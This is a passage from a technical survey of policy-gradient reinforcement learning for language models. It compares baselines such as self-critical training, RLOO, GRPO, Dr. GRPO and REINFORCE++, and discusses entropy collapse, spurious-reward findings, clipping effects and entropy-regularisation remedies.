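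A learned baseline can adapt to the prompt and to the text so far. The program trains a function $V_\phi$ to predict the final reward by minimising

$$\sum_t \left(R(x, y) - V_\phi(x, y_{<t})\right)^2$$

MIXER estimated the baseline with a linear function of the generator's internal state, which added little computation, and an early system for rewriting search queries used a small value network. The critic in PPO requires much more computation. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it is typically as large as the policy.

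If the program uses the predictions only as a baseline, their errors increase the variance of the gradient estimate but do not bias it, whereas in PPO with $\lambda$ below 1 they also bias it.

### Self-critical training

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, did without a learned baseline. For each image, their model samples one caption $y$ and writes another, $\hat{y}$, by greedy decoding. The greedy caption's reward is the baseline:

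$$A = R(x, y) - R(x, \hat{y})$$

The greedy caption doesn't depend on which caption the model samples, so the proof applies. A sampled caption becomes more likely only if it scores higher than the caption the model would produce in normal use.

Rennie and colleagues used CIDEr as the reward. CIDEr scores an image caption by how much its n-grams overlap with those of several human captions, giving more weight to rare n-grams. The table gives means and standard deviations over four random seeds.

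| Method | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 110.4 ± 0.5 |
| REINFORCE with a learned baseline | 113.2 ± 0.2 |
| Self-critical training | 113.8 ± 0.3 |

The best of the supervised models that Rennie and colleagues started from scored 97.9, so most of the improvement came simply from training on the score. Using a baseline added about three points, and the choice between the two baselines changed the score by 0.6. These are gains on the training reward, which favoured sentence fragments unless it counted the end marker as a word. Rennie and colleagues also found that sampling whole captions immediately after the supervised start was faster than MIXER's gradual schedule and worked at least as well.

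The method requires one extra output and one extra score per prompt. The extra computation is small for a ten-word caption but larger for an answer of several thousand tokens. ReMax, a 2023 method for large language models, uses the same baseline. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *REINFORCE++* that ReMax generates a complete response for the baseline and then doesn't train on it.

The greedy reward can also be far from the expected reward. In the first pass over the caption data, most sampled captions scored well below the greedy ones, and the variance of the gradient was much higher than with the learned baseline. After that pass, the variance was generally lower than with the learned baseline. In the three-output example, the greedy output, A, has the lowest reward, so the baseline is only 0.2 and sampling A has no effect.

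### Leaving one sample out

If the program samples several outputs for a prompt anyway, it can compare them with each other. With $K$ outputs, the leave-one-out baseline for output $k$ is the average reward of the others:

$$b_k = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne k} R(x, y_j)$$

The samples are independent, so $b_k$ doesn't depend on $y_k$ and the gradient stays unbiased. Every output is also used for training. RLOO uses this baseline.

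*A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) compared the leave-one-out baseline with the greedy-caption baseline on image captioning. Both methods sampled five captions per image, so only the baseline differed. Leave-one-out gave gradients with lower variance and raised the mean CIDEr over five seeds from 127.3 to 127.9, improving the score for every seed. It was also slightly faster because it needs no greedy caption. On a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the score rose from 126.6 to 129.6, though Luo did not repeat that comparison with other seeds.

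Using a single other sample as the baseline gave a score of 122.1, against 122.7 for the greedy caption. According to Luo, one sample is too noisy an estimate of the expected reward, while the greedy caption's reward may be biased but is more stable. The three-output example gives the same ordering. The table shows how much the estimate for A's logit varies when computed from one sampled output.

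| Baseline | Variance for A's logit |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0624 |
| Reward of one other sample | 0.0292 |
| Reward of the greedy output (0.2) | 0.0244 |
| Mean reward of four other samples | 0.0109 |
| Expected reward (0.48) | 0.0048 |

The drawback of leave-one-out is the time it takes to generate several outputs per prompt, but fairly few may be enough. In Ahmadian and colleagues' tests, RLOO won 61.3% of comparisons on average with two outputs per prompt and 61.9% with four. Even with two, it beat the running-average baseline in all three settings.

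### GRPO and the group's standard deviation

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, sampled 64 outputs for each mathematics question. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward $\mu$ and then divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The mean includes the output's own reward, which seems to break the condition in the proof. It turns out to be harmless. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for a group of $G$ outputs

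$$R_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

where $b_i$ is the leave-one-out baseline. Subtracting the group mean therefore gives RLOO's advantages multiplied by a constant, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

The next table shows a worked example for a group of four outputs with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.218.

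| Reward | Leave-one-out advantage | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.333 | −0.25 | −1.15 |
| 0.4 | −0.067 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 0.4 | −0.067 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.467 | 0.35 | 1.61 |

These GRPO figures use a standard deviation that averages the squared deviations over all four outputs. Some programs divide by $G - 1$ instead, which would give −0.99, −0.20, −0.20 and 1.39. *OR Else* (2026) notes that this convention, the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards all affect the estimate. It also includes a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero when all the rewards are equal.

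Dividing by $\sigma$ only rescales the advantages within a group, so its effect appears when the program combines several groups. If the rewards had been 0.42, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.48, the leave-one-out advantages would be ten times smaller, but GRPO's would be the same. With GRPO, a group of nearly equal answers therefore has as much influence as a group with large differences in quality. If the reward model's scores are noisy, part of the first group's influence comes from noise.

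Dividing by the standard deviation also limits how large one output's advantage can be. Raising the best reward in the group from 0.8 to 8 increases its GRPO advantage only from 1.61 to 1.73, because the outlier also increases the standard deviation. Hu and colleagues use the fact that each reward affects the standard deviation used to scale it to prove that GRPO's advantage is a biased estimate. The expected advantage is not proportional to how much better the output was, though this bias shrinks as the group grows.

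### Does the division favour easy and hard prompts?

Liu and colleagues point to another consequence, which they call difficulty bias. With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is small when almost all answers to a question are right or almost all are wrong, so GRPO gives these questions more weight. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses a group split 7–1 to illustrate the problem, and argues that GRPO puts the most emphasis on prompts where almost all answers get the same reward and little on prompts where the rewards are more evenly split.

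Bay and Yearick's calculation corrects that picture. If $k$ of $G$ answers are right, then $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Let $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ be the average log-probability gradients of the right and wrong answers. For a single prompt, the updates are

$$g_{\text{GRPO}} = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad g_{\text{no division}} = \sigma^2\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

The table gives the values for groups of eight.

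| Right answers | GRPO advantage, right answer | GRPO advantage, wrong answer | Update factor, GRPO | Update factor, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The evenly split group still has the larger factor, because in the other group only the lone right or wrong answer gets a very large advantage, and the other seven advantages are small. Division reduces the ratio of the two factors from about 2.3 to 1.5.

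Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards also changes what training maximises. Let $p$ be the model's success rate on a prompt. Without division, training maximises the average of $p$. With division and large groups, it maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. A gain of one percentage point therefore counts more than twice as much on a prompt with a success rate of 5% or 95% as on one with a success rate of 50%.

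Extra weight on hard prompts might be an advantage. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single parameter, and trained them for 150 steps. The hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with division and 0.88 without. However, a language model shares its parameters across prompts, so progress on one can help or hurt another, and the simulation leaves this out. Division also makes every update larger, so part of the gap may just reflect faster learning. Extra weight on easy prompts is harder to defend, because a prompt the model already solves 95% of the time has little room for improvement.

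### Dividing by the length of the output

GRPO's original objective also divides each output's sum over tokens by the output's length, so each token in a longer answer gets less weight. Training therefore favours short answers among correct ones, because it reinforces their tokens more strongly, and long answers among wrong ones, because it penalises their tokens less.

Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although it is not in PPO's formula. They suspect it came from pre-training code. That code packs text into blocks of a fixed length, so dividing by the length does not change the relative weight of the texts. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum output length.

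One experiment compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using mathematics questions and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Under both methods, answers became longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they continued to lengthen after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Wrong answers on the test questions were also substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO.

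The result affects how to interpret DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose answers grew steadily longer during reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by length may have contributed to this growth, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reason. The division cannot explain all of the growth, since answers also lengthened under Dr. GRPO, which omits it. Because Liu and colleagues removed both divisions at once, their comparison doesn't separate the effect of dividing by length from that of dividing by the standard deviation.

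The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven more methods that omit the division by length. However, without it, a 1,000-token answer contributes ten times as many terms to the gradient as a 100-token answer, so a few long outputs can dominate a batch.

### Normalising over the whole batch

REINFORCE++ keeps the division by a standard deviation but computes it over the whole batch:

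$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(R)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(R)}$$

In the full method, $R_i$ also includes a KL penalty. All prompts share the same denominator, so the division no longer gives more weight to very easy or very hard prompts. A single output has little effect on the average of a large batch, so the bias is very small. The method needs neither a critic nor several outputs per prompt.

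Like the running average, the batch mean ignores how hard each prompt is. Hu and colleagues therefore offer a second version that samples several outputs for each prompt, subtracts their mean reward, and then normalises over the batch. This removes the differences between prompts while still dividing by the same number for all of them.

They argue that comparing several answers to the same prompt encourages overfitting. In one test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only 30 problems from a 2024 competition and tested it on the 2025 competition. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

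| Method | 2024 problems (training), one attempt | 2025 problems, one attempt | 2025 problems, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| REINFORCE++ | 71.0 | 2.5 | 40.0 |

The model trained with GRPO gave answers averaging only 30 tokens, against 425 with REINFORCE++, so it had probably memorised the results. However, training on 30 problems is an extreme case, and REINFORCE++ had not yet fitted them as closely as GRPO had.

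In a more realistic test, Hu and colleagues used logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and changed only how advantages were computed. GRPO did slightly better on puzzles with two or three people, but REINFORCE++ did better with four or more. On puzzles with eight people, which were not in the training data, GRPO scored 20 and REINFORCE++ scored 36.

The differences almost disappeared on ordinary tasks. After training on about 8,000 mathematics problems, GRPO scored 73.0 on test problems of the same kind and REINFORCE++ scored 72.0. On harder competition problems, REINFORCE++ led by one or two points. With a reward model trained on human preferences, the two scored 46.8 and 46.7 on a chat benchmark, while RLOO scored 44.6 and the version of REINFORCE++ that subtracts group means scored 44.2. That version came first when models could run Python code to solve mathematics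 problems, averaging 24.1% against 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO.

### Which choices matter in large training runs

Large models can be trained without a critic. DeepSeek used GRPO for DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 600 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues also point to Mistral's reasoning model Magistral, whose developers used a method much like REINFORCE++ with group means and got stronger results from longer training. These successes don't show how another baseline would have done in the same run.

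The direct comparisons are much smaller. Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues used models of 7 or 8 billion, and say they lacked the computing power to try runs longer than 3,000 steps or reasoning longer than 8,000 tokens. They acknowledge that REINFORCE++ does not clearly beat GRPO when the test problems resemble the training problems.

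The choice of prompts and the size of the group may matter more than dividing by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick examined 215,608 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had attempted 64 times each. They calculated that with groups of eight, 44% of groups would be all correct or all wrong and so provide no gradient. With groups of 64, the figure was still 17%. In their simulation with groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation raised the share of the gradient contributed by very easy and very hard prompts from 14.3% to only 17.0%.

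A single group size also suits some prompts better than others. Small groups weaken GRPO's average update because more of them are unanimous. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11 outputs to reach 95% of the update a very large group would give, while a prompt with a 5% success rate needs 69. Discarding unanimous groups and sampling new ones, as DAPO does, gave the fastest learning in their simulation but took 3.5 times as many samples.

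GRPO collapsed in Zhang and colleagues' runs, which is a further reason not to divide by the standard deviation. Qi and colleagues' results with a critic leave open whether sampling groups is needed at all.

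## Why training narrows the output distribution, and entropy regularisation

Reinforcement learning tends to make a text generator less varied, whichever baseline the training program subtracts. The model puts more of its probability on a few tokens at each step, and its answers to a given prompt become more alike. This is partly intended, since training should make bad outputs rare. But a model that always writes the same answer can't learn any more, because its rewards no longer differ.

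### Entropy and the entropy bonus

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability. At position $t$ it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If four words each have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If one word has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of choices, which is 4 for the broad distribution and about 1.2 for the peaked one. Researchers usually report the average entropy over all positions in a batch of sampled outputs.

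Entropy regularisation adds this average to the training objective as a bonus:

$$J_\alpha(\theta) = J(\theta) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t\right]$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight given to variety relative to expected reward. At a single position, the bonus changes the logit of word $v$ by an amount proportional to $-\pi_v(\log \pi_v + H)$, where $\pi_v$ is the word's probability. In the peaked example, this lowers the logit of the top word and raises the logits of the three rare ones. The bonus is common in games and robotics, and an early system for rewriting search queries also used it.

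### Why sampling reinforces what was already likely

Suppose every output earns a reward of 1. The exact gradient is zero, but each step still changes the model, because REINFORCE raises the probability of whichever output it sampled. The table shows this for three outputs, A, B and C, with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and an entropy of 1.03. Each row gives the result of one step with a learning rate of 1.

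| Sampled output | Chance of sampling it | New probabilities of A, B and C | New entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.68, 0.18, 0.14 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.28, 0.56, 0.15 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.31, 0.23, 0.46 | 1.06 |
| Average | | | 0.92 |

The entropy falls on average, although every output receives the same reward of 1. Each update makes the sampled output more likely to be sampled again at the next step, and in half the cases that output is A, which was already the most likely. Subtracting a baseline of 1 would make every advantage zero and stop the drift.

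An informative reward doesn't remove the problem if the model rarely samples the best word. A word with a probability of 0.001 has about a 2% chance of appearing among 20 samples. Until it appears, training raises the probability of likely words that earn some reward, which makes the best word even less likely.

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) called this narrowing the peakiness effect. They first simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, starting from distributions that a real translation model had produced. With a constant reward, one REINFORCE step lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85.

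They then gave the correct token a reward of 2, the ten tokens that started out most probable a reward of 1, and all others 0. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 steps, so the model became almost deterministic. Yet the correct token became the most probable in that time only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, roughly the length they estimated for a real training run. This matters for real translation because, when their pretrained model did not rank the correct token first, that token was in fourth place or lower about half the time.

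### The dispute over translation

Choshen and colleagues also trained a full German-English translation system with a reward based on BLEU. Average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, while the BLEU score rose only from 30.31 to 30.73. When they replaced the reward with a constant value of 1, the score reached 30.72. They concluded that the improvement might come from the narrower output distribution and have little to do with the reward. The system did not learn at all when they subtracted a baseline that made the expected reward zero, and they took this as further evidence.

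Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that reusing the supervised training data in the first experiment had left the model little to learn. They ran a similar experiment and a second one in which the model had to adapt to a new collection of texts, IWSLT14. On familiar data, no method gained more than about 0.5 BLEU. The table shows the results for the new domain, along with the relative increase in the average probability of the model's top token.

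| Training | BLEU | Increase in top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.35 | |
| Constant reward | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward, running-average baseline | 24.53 | 95% |
| The same, with slightly narrower sampling | 24.86 | 95% |
| Minimum-risk training | 27.08 | 104% |
| Supervised training on human references | 29.38 | 25% |

The constant reward narrowed the model's output distribution the most. At the usual learning rate it made the translations worse, so the unchanged score in the table is presumably that of the starting model. A learning rate ten times lower raised the score by 0.09 on average. Informative rewards raised BLEU by up to 4.5 points, or 6.7 with minimum-risk training, which samples several outputs, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and compares their scores. Choshen and colleagues had proved that minimum-risk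 training can settle on parameters that do not maximise the expected reward, but it performed best of the reward-based methods in this comparison.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer's results are strong evidence against narrowing as a general explanation. Supervised training produced the best translations with the smallest increase in the top token's probability, and using a baseline improved results where Choshen and colleagues had found that doing so prevented learning. The earlier finding still holds for a model with almost nothing left to learn from its data, where a gain of 0.4 BLEU is no evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

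### Random rewards in mathematics

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported a similar puzzle with larger models in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, with GRPO and decided each answer's reward by a virtual coin toss. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1.

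The constant-reward effect cannot explain this, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a constant reward gives every sample an advantage of zero. Random rewards do differ within a group, but the advantages should cancel out over many samples. Shao and colleagues attributed the learning signal to clipping, whose upper limit restricts how much the probability of rare tokens can rise but does not restrict tokens that were already likely. When they removed clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, though individual runs still got better or worse by chance.

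In this model, the narrowing amplified a tendency to write Python code, even though the model could not run it. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the others. Random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues got a 15-point improvement without training by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

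Random rewards usually failed with other models. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92% of its answers, but it scored 39.9% with code and 61.5% in plain language. Every reward except the random one clearly improved this model, and nearly all of the improvement came from problems where it stopped using code.

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama3.1-8B managed 3.8%. To avoid this problem, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the model on newly generated calculation problems. Correct rewards improved its performance steadily, random and wrong ones gave unstable results, and inverted rewards made its performance collapse.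 *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on uninformative rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

Shao and colleagues' own results offer some support for this. On a 2025 competition whose questions were newer than the models' training data, the weak and uninformative rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) objects that researchers have found contamination only in test sets such as MATH-500, but this is a weak defence of gains measured on MATH-500.

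*Checking the Checkers* lists a third explanation, that strong models of any family can benefit from random rewards, and regards the question as open. Experiments with OLMo-2 in *Probe with Participation Trophies* suggest that the prompt matters too. When the training inputs were strings of random tokens, the outcome depended strongly on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

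Contamination and clipping could both contribute, since a memorised solution is also a highly probable one. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. Narrowing therefore seems to be general, while the improvement depends on whether the model's most likely answers are good. Shao and colleagues state in a February 2026 revision of their paper that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect improved capability.

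### How informative rewards lower entropy

With an informative reward, entropy can fall much faster. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Researchers use the term "entropy collapse" for such a fall to near zero.

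The relation between a model's score $R$ and its entropy $H$ was regular enough to fit with two constants:

$$R = -a\, e^{H} + b$$

With invented values of $a = 10$ and $b = 60$, an entropy of 1 corresponds to a score of 32.8, an entropy of 0.5 to 43.5, and an entropy of 0 to 50. The model cannot score above 50, because entropy cannot fall below 0. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models and predicted the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. GRPO, RLOO and a third algorithm followed the same curve, so the way they computed advantages made no difference to this relation.

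They also derived what makes entropy fall. For a model with a separate logit for each output, a small policy-gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \text{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left(\log \pi_\theta(y),\ \pi_\theta(y)\, A(y)\right)$$

where $A(y)$ is the output's advantage. Entropy falls if the likely outputs are also the better ones. In the example with three outputs, rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 for A, B and C favour the most likely output, and a full step along the exact gradient lowers the entropy from 1.03 to 0.99. If the rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the same kind of step raises it to 1.06. Pretrained models are usually right about which answers are good, so the covariance stayed positive throughout Cui and colleagues' test run. It was larger for easy prompts than for hard ones.

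A tiny share of tokens accounts for much of the effect. At the first training step of one model, covariance averaged 5.65 for the 0.02% of tokens where it was highest, and 0.003 across all tokens.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, attribute the fall in entropy to tokens with positive advantages. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, its entropy fell to 0.015, compared with 0.88 when they used only tokens with zero or negative advantages. This happens because the model mostly samples likely tokens, so rewarding the samples concentrates probability and penalising them spreads it out. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the fall more narrowly to tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high confidence. Leaving these out of training made entropy rise. This agrees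 with the covariance formula, in which rewarding an unlikely token can raise entropy.

*What Broke & Why* describes the result as a feedback loop, because a model with less entropy explores less and finds fewer new successes to reinforce. Taking several gradient steps per batch speeds up this loop. In Jin and colleagues' runs, entropy was 0.12 with one step per batch and 0.02 with four. Average accuracy rose only from 44.1% to 45.0%.

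The fitted curve describes training runs in which nobody intervened, and a model doesn't always have to give up entropy to improve. When Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its original level, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition continued to rise and eventually passed that of the run whose entropy collapsed. Cui and colleagues themselves warn that their fitted relation may not be universal.

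### The two clipping limits

Clipping's upper and lower limits have opposite effects on entropy. The upper limit lowers entropy by restricting how much rare tokens in good answers can gain probability, while the lower limit raises it by restricting how much tokens in bad answers can lose. The tokens affected by the lower limit are also mostly rare, because a token with a probability of 0.99 needs a much larger change in its logit than a rare token does to lose a fifth of its probability.

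Park and colleagues proved both effects for a simplified model in which one token dominates each position. That assumption is fairly realistic. In a three-billion-parameter model, the top token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The assumption also matters for the result. A network with untrained weights spreads its probability almost evenly across tokens, and random rewards left its entropy roughly constant.

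With both clipping limits at the usual 20%, the upper limit had the larger effect, which explains why random rewards lower entropy overall. Correct rewards lower entropy even without an upper limit, so clipping is only part of the cause of entropy collapse.

Removing the upper limit from a seven-billion-parameter model raised the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%, while its average accuracy hardly changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%. Removing the lower limit instead reduced the share solved to 50.2% and average accuracy to 35.6%. These are averages over three runs that varied by several points.

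DAPO, the method that discards unanimous groups, raises the upper clipping limit to 28% and keeps the lower one at 20%. In Jin and colleagues' test, this asymmetric clipping prevented collapse and raised entropy to 0.54. They point out that entropy can drift because the method sets no target for it. Cui and colleagues saw early improvement with asymmetric clipping, then instability and falling scores.

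### Why a uniform bonus works badly

An entropy bonus is meant to counter this narrowing, but its coefficient is very hard to set for a language model. Cui and colleagues found that values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept it stable but did not improve the score. In the setup described in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 0.005 made entropy explode by step 40.

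The size of the vocabulary is one reason. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 0.7 and three others have 0.1 each, which gives an entropy of 0.94 nats. Making all four equally likely would raise it to 1.39. Spreading a tenth of the probability evenly over 100,000 nonsense tokens would instead raise it to 2.32. The bonus therefore increases about three times as much from adding the nonsense tokens as from making the sensible ones equally likely.

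Longer texts make this worse. If each position had a 10% chance of a nonsense token, only about three in 100,000 texts of 100 tokens would contain none. Each nonsense token also creates an unfamiliar context, which makes the model less certain of the next token. When Jiang and colleagues examined the model after the explosion, its first-token probabilities were nearly uniform over the vocabulary and its output was mostly meaningless. The bonus causes less trouble in standard simulated robot tasks, where the robot has only a few joints to control for perhaps a thousand steps.

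Sampling at a higher temperature flattens the probabilities during generation. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that this delays entropy collapse but does not prevent it. Cui and colleagues found that a KL penalty kept entropy stable in their tests but lowered the score.

### Comparing the remedies

SIREN, a method by Jiang and colleagues, makes the bonus selective. It computes entropy only over the smallest set of tokens that together hold most of the probability, so nonsense tokens bring no bonus. It applies the bonus only at the positions with the highest entropy, which tend to be words such as "Once" or "Then" that begin a new step of reasoning. It also penalises the squared difference between the current entropy and its initial value, so raising entropy without limit brings no gain. On five mathematics benchmarks, SIREN's average accuracy was 46.1%, compared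 with 44.5% for a uniform bonus and 44.2% for no bonus. When the most common of several answers counted as the model's answer, the figures were 54.6%, 49.2% and 48.7%.

An entropy floor applies the entropy bonus only when entropy drops below a threshold. The program raises the bonus coefficient at each step below the threshold and lowers it at each step above, so nobody has to guess the right coefficient in advance.

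Cui and colleagues act on the tokens with the highest covariance. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a random few of these tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov penalises changes to the probabilities of high-covariance tokens. Jin and colleagues' reweighting method multiplies the loss on positive-advantage tokens by a factor between 0 and 1, which falls when entropy is below the target and rises when entropy is above it.

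Jin and colleagues compared most of these remedies on one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on mathematics with four gradient steps per batch. The table shows percentages averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and, separately, over two benchmarks for programming and following instructions.

| Method | Maths, average accuracy | Maths, solved within 64 attempts | Other tasks, average accuracy | Entropy |
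|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 | |
| GRPO | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.1 | 0.02 |
| Asymmetric clipping | 44.0 | 73.8 | 18.6 | 0.54 |
| Entropy floor | 45.4 | 73.8 | 18.0 | 0.31 |
| Clip-Cov | 45.0 | 75.8 | 19.5 | 0.21 |
| KL-Cov | 43.5 | 74.4 | 19.2 | 0.20 |
| Reweighting | 45.7 | 73.2 | 19.4 | 0.19 |

All five remedies increased the share of problems solved within 64 attempts. None changed average accuracy in mathematics by more than 1.5 points, and all lowered average accuracy on the other tasks, mainly because of a drop in programming. So variety helps most when someone can use many attempts, for example by checking each answer and keeping a correct one.

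The ranking of the methods is much less certain, because each group found its own method best. Cui and colleagues reported that KL-Cov raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.8 to 52.2 and a seven-billion-parameter model's from 38.6 to 40.6. But KL-Cov came last on average mathematics accuracy in Jin and colleagues' comparison, and tied with a uniform bonus in Jiang and colleagues'. The larger model's gain may be real, since the other two comparisons used smaller models, but it comes from a single study.

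Higher entropy may also help keep a model's confidence informative. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. GRPO raised the probability of both and reduced the gap, so the model's confidence became a weaker sign of correctness. Jin and colleagues found that a small entropy bonus reduced this effect and that a negative bonus, which speeds up entropy collapse, made it worse.

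### Losing whole solution strategies

Training can make a model more accurate on average but very unlikely to solve some problems that it used to solve occasionally. In Jin and colleagues' GRPO run, average accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.8% to 72.1%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 95.6% to 90.8%. That share also fell on the instruction-following benchmark, from 80.5% to 70.4%.

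Shao and colleagues' data show how one approach can crowd out another. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted 325 of the MATH-500 problems with code and 175 in plain language. After 150 steps with a reward for putting the final answer in a box, it used plain language for only 34. When the reward was for correct answers, it used plain language for 263, and its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 71.4% under the box reward. The box reward was the same for both approaches, and training with it reinforced the model's existing preference for code.

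Average token entropy is a poor way to detect that a model has lost one of its approaches to a problem. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer in code or in plain language, and a single token decides which. The choice at that token has an entropy of 0.69 nats, which adds only 0.0007 to the average over a 1,000-token answer. The model could therefore lose one of the two approaches entirely with almost no change in the average. Counting the approaches in a sample of answers would reveal the loss directly.

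## Keeping the model close to where it started

An entropy bonus rewards any spread of probability, even over nonsense. Two other methods keep the model's output close to human-like text. One adds the supervised loss on human references to the reinforcement learning loss. The other penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of itself made before reinforcement learning.

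### Mixing in supervised training

The mixed loss is a weighted sum:

$$L(\theta) = \lambda\, L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{ML}}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the negative of the expected reward, $L_{\text{ML}}$ is the maximum-likelihood loss, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. At each training step, the program scores a sampled output, takes a human reference for the same input, and adds the two weighted gradients. If $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the next word in the reference has a probability of 0.3, the supervised part pushes that word's logit up by (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07, regardless of the reward.

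MIXER also combined the two losses, but it phased out the supervised loss. Later systems for news summaries kept a fixed mixture, and a later negotiation system interleaved supervised updates with reinforcement learning.

The method needs human references throughout training. It also restrains the model only indirectly, because the supervised loss measures how probable the human text is under the model and is not computed on the model's own outputs.

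### Charging for divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models on text that the current model writes:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Training then maximises

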